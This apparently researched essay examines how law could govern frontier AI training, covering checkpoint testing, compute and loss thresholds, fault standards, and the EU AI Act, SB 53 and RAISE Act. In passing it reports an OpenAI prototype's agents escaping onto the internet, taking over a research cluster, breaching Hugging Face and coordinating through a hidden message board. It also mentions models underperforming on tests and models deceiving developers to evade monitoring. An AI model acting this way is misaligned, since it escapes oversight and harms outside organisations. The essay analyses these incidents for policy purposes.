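Because forecasts fail, Belfield wants companies to watch for surprises during training. The usual method is to save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and test it. A checkpoint from pre-training is awkward to test because it only continues the text it receives. Testers must first tune it to follow instructions, and quick tuning may not bring out abilities that full post-training will.

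The timing of the tests matters too. Suppose the law required a test at 10^24 operations and another each time the total doubled. In a run of 10^26 operations, the last test before the end would come at 6.4 × 10^25, so the final 36% of the computation would go unchecked until the run was over. Reinforcement learning can add a lot of skill with little computation, so a schedule based on operations would probably require too few tests during the stage in which the OpenAI agents got onto the internet.

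That stage also produces evidence in the records of each attempted task, though someone has to read and interpret them. A developer that learns something alarming at this point can still stop the run, tighten the sandbox or delete the checkpoint before it has a finished product that it is reluctant to lose.

### Why a failed test proves little

Once training ends, the developer can test the model more thoroughly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test of biological weapons risk in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps, with and without a model. The testers then measure how much the model improves the novices' success rate. Some developers also state in advance which capabilities they would find intolerable without sufficient safeguards, which makes it harder to change the standard after seeing the results.

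Success in a fair test shows that a model has a capability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. If testers ask a model for a working exploit 100 times and never get one, its true success rate could still be 3%, since a model with that rate would fail all 100 attempts in about one of every 20 such tests. At that rate, an attacker who let the model try 1,000 times could expect about 30 exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, which produced two exploits in several hundred attempts, would probably have looked harmless in a test of 20 attempts.

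Results also depend on how well the testers use the model. Researchers call this elicitation, which includes writing better prompts, supplying better tools and allowing more computing time. In its summary of work by Pimpale and colleagues, the safety group Apollo Research gives separate forecasts for agents with little and with extensive elicitation, because the same model can score very differently. Customers may be better at elicitation than the testers were, or somebody may find a better method a year later, even though the weights have not changed. Models may also perform worse in tests than they could elsewhere.

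When testers find no dangerous capability, the strength of that evidence therefore depends on how hard they looked. If a developer relied on such a result in court, the judge would have to ask how many attempts the testers made, what tools they used and whether they tried tuning the model, as someone who stole it would.

### Training compute as a trigger

A law needs a trigger, a fact that brings its duties into force. Ideally, the trigger would be easy to measure before training and closely related to danger, but no candidate meets both criteria.

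For several years, training compute was the favoured proxy for a model's capabilities. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues argue that training requires computing power, that a developer can estimate the amount beforehand, and that an authority can verify it afterwards. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, which cannot afford such large runs. Pistillo and colleagues wanted a threshold only to select models for closer scrutiny, and they accepted that better algorithms could undermine it. Caputo raised a similar concern in January 2025, when legislators were relying on thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations while companies were turning to reasoning models, which improve by means other than larger pre-training runs.

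In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that this figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. A threshold of 10^26 operations may therefore have covered the most dangerous Claude models while missing several others near the frontier.

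Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10^26 operations is too high and said that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers, although it expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors' because it believes it trains more efficiently. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers. He puts leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold Anthropic recommends, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure, four days after Sacks spoke, suggests that this gap is exaggerated for at least one leading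 company.

Lowering the threshold would help only temporarily. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that now takes 10^26 operations to train would take 10^25 in about two years. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would subject more harmless training runs to regulation.

### The dispute over pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki proposes loss as a different measure. He argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so developers should use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He wants them to agree on limits, based on loss "and other measurements", that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects better algorithms.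 Developers can also track it throughout pre-training, instead of waiting for a finished model.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and useful for forecasting a model's strength. He objects to using it as a limit mainly because it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. He supports this with OpenAI's published losses and the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method, to combine results from many benchmarks into one number, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The figures below come from Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

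| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one. Broader data are consistent with this conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the public version of the index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. That was roughly when companies adopted reasoning models and reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's loss was barely changing at the time.

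Kaplan also thinks developers could easily evade a limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as strong. And a limit on pre-training alone would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

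Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's software splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 117 on the same passage. A model that divides the passage into 130 tokens averages 0.90 per token, while one that divides it into 180 averages 0.65 and looks far more advanced. Measuring loss per letter would correct for this, but companies also use different test data, and OpenAI's came from its own code.

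Pachocki never proposed relying on loss alone, so part of the disagreement is about emphasis. The evidence supports using a sharp fall in loss as a warning that a developer should test more often, but not treating a high loss as proof that a model is safe.

### Measured capability and company spending

Measured capability is the regulatory trigger most closely tied to the danger. Kaplan would rely mainly on it, combining an overall score for the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also place outside auditors inside the companies, since a developer that runs its own tests has some control over whether the results trigger regulation.

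The obvious weakness of a capability trigger is that the test result arrives after training, too late to guide a developer on the first day, when its computers must already be secure. Tests also stop distinguishing between models as the models improve. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the example of MMLU, a general knowledge test on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so scores stopped improving soon afterwards. A benchmark named in a statute would have to be replaced every few years. An overall score, such as 149, also doesn't show whether a model can break into a network.

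The last candidate is a company's annual spending on AI research, including computing. Auditors already check company accounts. Spending also covers post-training and the many small experiments behind better algorithms, which a threshold for a single training run leaves out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI itself after accounting for growth in the company's research computing, and sees this as a reason to regulate such computing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing and label each job's purpose. They designed the log to verify a slowdown, but it could also show which companies are large enough to have duties.

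A spending threshold would cover a rich firm whose models only forecast the weather and miss a developer who fine-tunes an existing model on a small budget. Spending is a suitable basis for giving companies permanent duties, such as having a security plan and a testing team, but it can't show which weights are dangerous. Legislators could sensibly use spending or compute to decide who must test, and the test results to decide what precautions a particular model needs.

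### One hundred training runs

How well a test must work depends on what happens to developers whose models fail it. In an invented example, companies carry out 100 training runs in a year, and five of those runs produce a model that can break into defended networks. An authority applies the same hacking test to all 100 models and can set the pass mark at any of three levels.

| Score that counts as dangerous | Dangerous runs found | Dangerous runs missed | Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Share of flagged runs that are dangerous |
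|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 2 | 5 | 38% |
| Medium | 4 | 1 | 19 | 17% |
| Low | 5 | 0 | 38 | 12% |

At the medium setting, 77 runs pass and one of them is dangerous. A pass therefore usefully lowers the chance of danger from 5% to about 1.3%. Of the 23 runs that the test flags, 19 are harmless. Those mistakes are tolerable if a flag means that the company must spend a month on better tests, but not if it means deleting the model or facing prosecution. With penalties that severe, the authority would have to choose the high setting and miss two out of five dangerous models.

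Testing every run produces more false alarms. If the five dangerous runs were among 1,000 instead of 100, the medium setting would still find four of them but would also wrongly flag 199 harmless ones. This is the best remaining argument for a compute threshold. A threshold helps if it removes most of the harmless runs before the expensive testing begins, even if it can't identify the dangerous ones.

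### Whether a developer can avoid an ability

The most direct way for a developer to keep an ability out of a model is to leave the relevant material out of its training. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this in October 2026, removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). It failed twice as many tasks as a result, but still scored far higher than the previous model, Kimi K3, which had scored 33%.

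*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, which included much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Most of the rise from 33% therefore probably came from general improvement at programming and long tasks, as happened with Mythos Preview. Filtering attacks out of the training data does not remove those skills, and a company could not filter out programming without losing most of what it sells.

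Filtering from the beginning of pre-training seems to work better for knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models which had never seen the filtered material withstood up to 10,000 steps of later training on 300 million tokens intended to teach it to them. That was more than ten times the resistance achieved by the best methods applied after training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by adjusting the weights from time to time during pre-training to make the model worse at medicine, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to bring this model up to the level of an unfiltered one as to do the same with a model protected only by data filtering.

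The largest reported advantage was in a model with a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a commercial developer would be unlikely to want to suppress all medical knowledge. But the contrast with Moonshot suggests that dangerous biology is easier to remove than hacking ability. Facts about pathogens come from a limited set of texts that a developer can find and remove, while hacking uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming. A law could reasonably expect a developer to filter out much of the most dangerous biology, but not to build a model that excels at programming and is incapable of hacking.

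Even then, the developer has some control, since it chooses whether to start the run, how well to isolate it and who can copy the weights.

### Fault and the generalist

Suppose a statute made it an offence to intentionally train a model that can break into defended networks. The generalist, which wants a model for ordinary commercial work, does not aim to produce this ability, so training its first such model would not be an offence. Training a second might be, even if the generalist's purpose had not changed, because practical certainty about a result counts as intention. A company that already has a model with this ability can be practically certain that a stronger successor, trained in much the same way, will have it too.

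If the statute required knowledge, test results would usually come too late to show that the developer knew about the dangerous capability when making the model. They could still support a charge of keeping the weights without protecting them.

If recklessness were enough for liability, a frontier developer could hardly deny knowing of the risk, although a court would have to decide whether a general expectation of "further transformative capabilities" is specific enough. The court would then consider whether taking the risk was justified. Isolating the training run, testing at checkpoints, securing the weights and the model's ordinary usefulness would all favour the developer of a general-purpose model.

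Under a negligence standard, the prosecution would not have to prove that the developer was aware of the risk. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that in civil claims for damages, courts could treat a large amount of training compute as a sign that harm was foreseeable. That still makes sense for large runs, but after Kaplan's disclosure a developer cannot argue that it had no reason to worry about a run just because it used fewer than 10^26 operations. Many people would think negligence too slight a fault for prison, but it is a common basis for fines and damages. It would also cover companies like OpenAI in July, where different people held pieces of the knowledge and had not put them together.

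### Fault and the tuner

Someone who fine-tunes published weights may know more about the result than the developer of a general-purpose model does. A person who adds back the cyberattack material that Moonshot removed intends the model to become better at hacking, even if they are only curious. An offence of training a model with intent to create that ability would cover them.

Another tuner might train Kimi K3.1 Pro on legal documents to make it a better assistant for solicitors. This training has nothing to do with the ability to hack, which is already in the weights. But a tuner who has read Moonshot's announcement knows the ability is there. A knowledge requirement would therefore protect only tuners who had not read about the model they were using, and that is a poor reason to treat them differently.

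Recklessness and negligence standards are fairer to the tuner because they take circumstances into account. Leaving the solicitors' version on an ordinary laptop is not an unjustified risk, since anybody can download the original. Publishing a version with its hacking skills restored is different because it gives strangers something they did not already have. A reasonable hobbyist cannot carry out months of expert testing, but could be expected to run a cheap public benchmark before sharing a model tuned on exploits.

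### The incentive not to test

If only developers that know about a dangerous ability are liable, a developer has a reason not to find out. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model can break into defended networks. If a test confirmed this, the law would make the company delete the model, at a cost of $1 billion. An accurate test therefore has an expected cost of $50 million, plus the testers' pay, while not testing costs nothing. The company could also test badly, by making few attempts with poor tools, and then show a court that it had found no such ability.

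Courts can already treat a person who deliberately avoids learning an obvious truth as if he knew it, much as the judges in *Warner* treated the man who did not look inside his package. This approach works against a company whose employees discussed the advantages of not knowing in emails, but less well against one that was merely busy or that ran a weak test in good faith.

The better rule would require developers to test their models and treat failure to test as a breach. The authority would then have to prove only that the company did not carry out the required tests, not what the model can do. British law already does this with drivers, who commit an offence if they refuse a breath test without a reasonable excuse, whether or not they have been drinking.

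The fine needed to make developers test depends on what they must do after a bad result. If the authority catches half the companies that skip the test, the fine must exceed $100 million to outweigh an expected saving of $50 million. If a bad result meant spending $20 million on security instead of deleting the model, the expected cost of testing would fall to $1 million, and a fine of just over $2 million would be enough. Treating developers harshly when they find a dangerous ability therefore makes the duty to look for one harder to enforce.

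A law that requires testing must also set a standard for the tests, or companies will choose easy ones. Outside testers would help, as would a requirement to record the number of attempts and the tools used. The law could also give a developer a fixed period after a bad result to secure the weights without liability for having made them, much as the British law on image generators protects people who promptly get rid of a file they never asked for. Moonshot voluntarily published an account of how it had measured and reduced its model's ability to write exploits, which would have been an admission of guilt if it were an offence to knowingly hold a model that can hack.

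## Registration, licensing and security duties, and what AI laws now require before release

A regulator can require an account like Moonshot's without treating it as an admission of guilt. Criminal law forbids conduct and holds people blameworthy for it, whereas regulation usually permits the conduct on conditions, such as filing a form, vetting staff or passing an inspection. A company may breach a condition just by missing a deadline, so a breach carries less blame than most crimes and rarely leads to prison. Legislators can therefore impose liability with less proof of fault.

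The Supreme Court of Canada set out one way of doing this in *R v City of Sault Ste Marie* (1978), where a city's rubbish contractor had polluted a creek. For such "public welfare" offences, the prosecution has to prove only that the pollution happened, and the defendant can escape conviction by proving that it took all reasonable care. Under a similar rule for AI, if the generalist's weights were stolen, an authority could act against the company without proving what it knew about its model. The company could defend itself with records of its tests and security.

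### Mill on the sale of poisons

In the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill used poisons as an example of dangerous goods with honest uses. If people bought poison only to commit murder, he wrote, the state could rightly ban its manufacture and sale. But people also want poisons for innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would affect those uses too. Mill was also wary of giving the state wide powers to prevent crime, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier, and officials could use that to justify restricting nearly anything.

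Mill proposed a register of poison sales. The seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the type and amount of poison, and the buyer's stated purpose. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a witness. Mill thought this would barely hinder honest buyers but would make it much harder to misuse the poison without detection. He rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase because it would make poison expensive for legitimate users and sometimes impossible to obtain. The Arsenic Act 1851 already required arsenic sellers to keep a similar register.

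Mill therefore accepted a duty to give notice but rejected a general licensing rule. Like his register of poison sales, a register of training runs would help investigators after an attack, because they could see which companies held models able to carry it out. It would cost a large developer very little.

A register would do less to prevent theft and accidents. A poisoner who has signed a poison register knows that the police may read it, but a thief who copies a model's weights never signs anything. A register also wouldn't have kept OpenAI's agents off the internet. To reduce those dangers, the law must also regulate how the holder secures and contains the model.

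### Laboratories that hold dangerous germs

American law on dangerous germs now combines a register with security duties, but it began by regulating only transfers. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with links to white supremacist groups, obtained plague bacteria by post under false pretences. Possessing them was not a crime, and prosecutors convicted him only of wire fraud. Congress responded in 1996 with rules on shipping listed germs. In 2002, after the anthrax letters of the previous autumn, it extended the rules to laboratories that already had such germs and were not shipping them.

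The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the scheme, called the Federal Select Agent Program. A laboratory must register before it acquires a listed agent, such as the anthrax bacterium or the Ebola virus, and say where it will keep the agent and what work it will do. It must name an official responsible for compliance, and the FBI checks the background of everyone who will have access. The laboratory must also write a security plan, keep records of its stock and of who handles it, accept inspections, and report any theft, loss or release immediately. For the most dangerous agents, it must keep assessing whether its staff are suitable.

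Some experiments need separate approval even in a registered laboratory. One example is making a listed germ resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, if the germ is not known to acquire that resistance naturally. The government controls the creation of this new ability even when the scientist holds the germ lawfully and intends only to publish a paper. A similar AI law could let a registered company train most models freely and require permission only for particular training runs, such as one meant to make a model better at breaking into networks.

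The rules also deal sensibly with accidental discovery. A hospital laboratory that finds a listed germ in a patient's sample has done nothing wrong, but it must secure the germ, report it and, normally within seven days, either destroy it or send it to a registered laboratory. The generalist is in much the same position when tests show that its model has a dangerous capability. Few legislators would make a company delete a commercial model within a week, but a law could give the company a week to report the result and then require it to meet a higher security standard for as long as it kept the weights.

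The scheme is backed by criminal penalties that increase with the degree of blame. A person who knowingly possesses a listed agent without registering faces up to five years in prison, while possessing a germ without a peaceful justification carries up to ten.

The select agent rules depend on a list, and a similar list would be harder to write for AI. An inspector can identify a pathogen by testing a sample from a freezer, but a model's weights look much the same whatever the model can do. An authority would therefore need its own testers, or reliable outside ones, to decide which models belonged on the list.

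### The EU AI Act

Neither the EU nor any American state requires a developer to get permission before training a powerful model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, and can use the notice to argue that its model is an exception. A company planning a steady 90-day run of 10^26 operations would pass the threshold on the ninth day. It knows this from its own plan, so the notice may be due before training has properly begun.

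Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

But the Act places these duties on a "provider", and a company that develops a model counts as a provider only if it also places the model on the market or puts an AI system into service under its own name. A system is a model together with the software and tools that let it do things. A company that trained a model and stored it unused would do neither, so it would probably not even have to send the notice.

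Article 2(6) of the Act also exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, points out that it is still unclear whether Article 2(8) exempts planning, pre-training and post-training, or only some of these.

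The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, covers development more directly. Signatories must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and continue developing it only if they judge the risks acceptable. According to Kwon and Casper, signatories must also re-evaluate a model after certain increases in its training compute, the compute it uses to answer, or the tools it can use. They must report serious incidents even if they never release the model.

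The promise to stop unacceptable development is the closest thing to a restriction on training in the European rules, but its practical force is uncertain. Companies choose whether to sign, and signatories set their own risk levels and decide when a change in a model is large enough to matter. They don't have to submit detailed reports on a model's test results until it goes on the market. The Code also applies only to models that the Act already covers, so it is unclear whether it applies to internal use.

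### Whether the EU Act covers internal use

The best argument that the Act covers internal use comes from its definitions. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use" in the EU. This definition applies to systems, and the Act mentions general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. But under Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo thinks this would cover most internal use that matters, because a model has to be connected to code, tools and computing before it can do much work for its developer.

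Pistillo also argues that if the Act covered internal systems but excluded those built on general-purpose models, it would regulate a company's weaker internal tools and leave its strongest ones unregulated. The Commission's guidelines also support this side, since they list using a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market.

Opponents can cite the same text, whose definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According to Recital 97, a company's duties also do not apply to purely internal use of its own model, provided that the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. One version of the argument depends on reading "placing on the market" to include use by the company's own staff, which stretches ordinary language and leaves little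 difference between that phrase and "putting into service".

The Act's text probably supports covering a model that a company's employees in Europe use for everyday work, since it is hard to argue that an agent that writes most of the code for a company's products is inessential to them. The case for coverage is weaker when an American company's staff use a model only in California. Pistillo suggests that the Act could still apply if the company shared the model's output with employees in Europe, but the company could avoid this by keeping the output in the United States.

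Using a model to do AI research is the hardest case, because of the exemption for scientific research. Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which treats scientific research more leniently than research aimed at products. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. It counts scaling up a production process in a pilot plant as product research.

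By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive so they can study deception in the laboratory, but not a system that improves the training of the company's next commercial model. Pistillo admits that size is an imperfect test, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but plainly scientific. Purpose is also an imperfect test, because a general discovery about how models learn may end up in next year's product.

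None of this would clearly have brought OpenAI's research prototype under the Act when its agents reached Hugging Face. Even on Pistillo's reading, the Act exempts testing before any internal or external deployment. The duty to manage risks during development might have applied to a company that had signed the Code and intended to sell the model, but OpenAI never meant to release that prototype.

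### California's SB 53

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026 and explicitly covers internal use. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later tuning. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained or started to train such a model, and the heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company can therefore acquire legal duties by starting a training run. Tuning an existing model normally does not create these duties, because they depend on how much computing the person doing the tuning has used or intends to use.

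A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages catastrophic risks from its own use of its models. The definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes risks from developing and storing a model. But the law sets no minimum standard for security, so compliance may depend on whether a company follows its own framework, however weak or strong that framework is.

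The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or to use one "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper note that the law never defines "extensively". It could refer to how many employees use the model, how long they use it, or how much the company relies on its output. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to wide internal use, which would probably count under any definition. Daily use by a dozen researchers to improve a model's successor might not count, although it could be far more dangerous.

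The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Officials receive only the summary, and no independent body has to check it. A system can also change a good deal between summaries. Kwon and Casper imagine one that a company assesses in January, then tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more, even if the company considered each change too small to report.

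Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a model, summarising its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Deployment means giving a third party access to the model, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating it. Giving Mythos Preview to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing was therefore not deployment, but giving it to partner companies for security work probably was.

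The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The definition is narrow, and covers unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer whose model was stolen would therefore not have to tell the state under this provision until somebody had been hurt, unless another part of the definition applied.

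One such part covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that the Hugging Face incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, although the agents with the hidden message board might seem to fit this description. OpenAI revealed the incident voluntarily.

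### Requests for change, and a lawsuit

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. According to Constantin, OpenAI wants developers to monitor these models for serious incidents and to have cybersecurity protections throughout development. It was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law. It made the request ten days before the year's legislative session ended, which left very little time to act on it.

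OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident is also narrow. It would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, as happened to Hugging Face, but not the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster, because no outside organisation was involved. It also might not cover a model that shut down a hospital's computers without reading any files.

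In September the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, said that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 when it released its Astra models. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and the Midas Project said the company had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation shows how a voluntary policy can become legally binding once a statute requires the company to follow it.

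California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to his office's press release, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety, Scripps News reports in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

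Public nuisance law covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the public. It can apply before a company deploys a product, so if the state wins, developers in California could have a general duty of care during training and testing. Companies would learn what that duty required from judgments after accidents. A written rule would be better because they could read it before starting a training run. The allegation about misleading the public is narrower, since a company could avoid it by promising less.

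### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. The amendments brought the Act closer to California's SB 53. In the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the compute and revenue thresholds, the definition of "deploy" and most of the duties on internal use are the same as in SB 53.

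New York is stricter in some respects. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while California requires them only to describe their approach. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, though New York defines such incidents just as narrowly. A large developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. Violations, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, can bring fines of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one.

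The most unusual provision is a register. No large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The ban applies to development by itself, so a company that never released anything would still have to file. Kwon and Casper see this as a partial answer to a circular problem, in which regulators cannot demand information from a company until they know the law applies to it, and cannot easily tell whether it applies without that information.

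This register records much less than Mill's would have. The statement lists the company's name, its addresses, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. The developer renews it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. Mill's poison seller would have recorded what each customer bought, how much and why, but a developer does not have to list its models, say what they can do or describe its training plans. Under this provision, the office cannot refuse permission because a planned model is too dangerous, so the scheme is registration rather than licensing.

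The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A company that trains its models outside the state and keeps them away from its New York staff can stay off the register until it sells to customers in New York. New York also has no equivalent of California's whistleblower protections for employees, who may be the only people outside management who know about an unreleased model.

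### Company policies and OpenAI's "Critical" level

Some developers set themselves stricter rules for training than any of these laws impose. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. This self-imposed duty begins when a model acquires the capability, but it depends on the company noticing that the model has reached that level.

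A model is rated Critical for computer security if, with suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance at each step. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra met this definition, and its *Path to Astra* calls Astra the first model the company had rated Critical. Britain's AI Security Institute has since said its tests support the rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released both with additional safeguards, so a Critical rating does not bar release.

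OpenAI had begun to act while test results were uncertain. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the company's plans to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, reports that it also paused some frontier training. This was sensible, since waiting for proof would have meant continuing to train an unprotected model.

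The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing OpenAI needs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A competitor that skipped the monitoring could use that computing to train a stronger model. That is a good reason to require such precautions by law, because a company is more likely to accept the extra computing if its rivals have to do the same.

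Other companies' policies cover a different danger, which is that a model could speed up or automate AI research. Pistillo lists thresholds for this at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. One version of Anthropic's policy set the threshold at a model that could do all the work of a junior remote researcher. Google has a threshold for a model that could replace any of its AI capabilities teams at about the same cost. METR's review of Anthropic's July models suggests that these levels are no longer far off.

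A company can change rules it wrote itself. OpenAI was already revising its framework in August, while it was still deciding whether Astra was Critical. The revision may well make the rules stricter, but the company could weaken them by the same procedure. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can then enforce the new version, but it cannot require the company to keep the old one.

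### Duties at each stage

| Law or policy | Trigger | Stage | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Training, if the company will be a provider | Notify the Commission within two weeks |
| EU AI Act | A model with systemic risk | Release, and possibly internal use | Test, reduce risks, secure the weights, report incidents |
| EU Code of Practice | Signing it, for models the Act covers | Development onwards | Assess risks and continue only if they are acceptable |
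| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Training and storage | Publish and follow a framework that covers security of unreleased weights |
| SB 53 | The same | Internal use | Send a summary of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| SB 53 | The same | Release | Publish a report on risks and tests |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, with a connection to New York | Training, internal use and release | File a disclosure statement, and meet duties close to California's |
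| OpenAI's framework | A "Critical" capability | Development onwards | Have adequate safeguards in place |

Suppose a company that works in California and has more than $500 million in revenue uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model that can break into defended networks, then stores the model without using it. The company must publish a framework and follow its own security rules. It does not have to tell any American authority that the model exists, since the quarterly summaries concern internal use, and no inspector will visit. If someone steals the weights, the company need not report the theft as a critical safety incident until somebody is hurt or another part of the definition applies. By contrast, a laboratory with a single vial of anthrax must register, have its staff vetted and report a loss at once.

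Most of these duties do not apply below the thresholds. SB 53 imposes no duties on a developer whose model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, even if the model has the same capability as one above California's threshold. The same is apparently true for most of the Claude models released in 2026. The EU's lower threshold would cover the developer in this example, but only if it became a provider. Neither California nor New York sets a minimum security standard for the frameworks it requires, although *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill before New York's Senate, would introduce minimum standards there.

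## Bills and proposals that would restrict training itself

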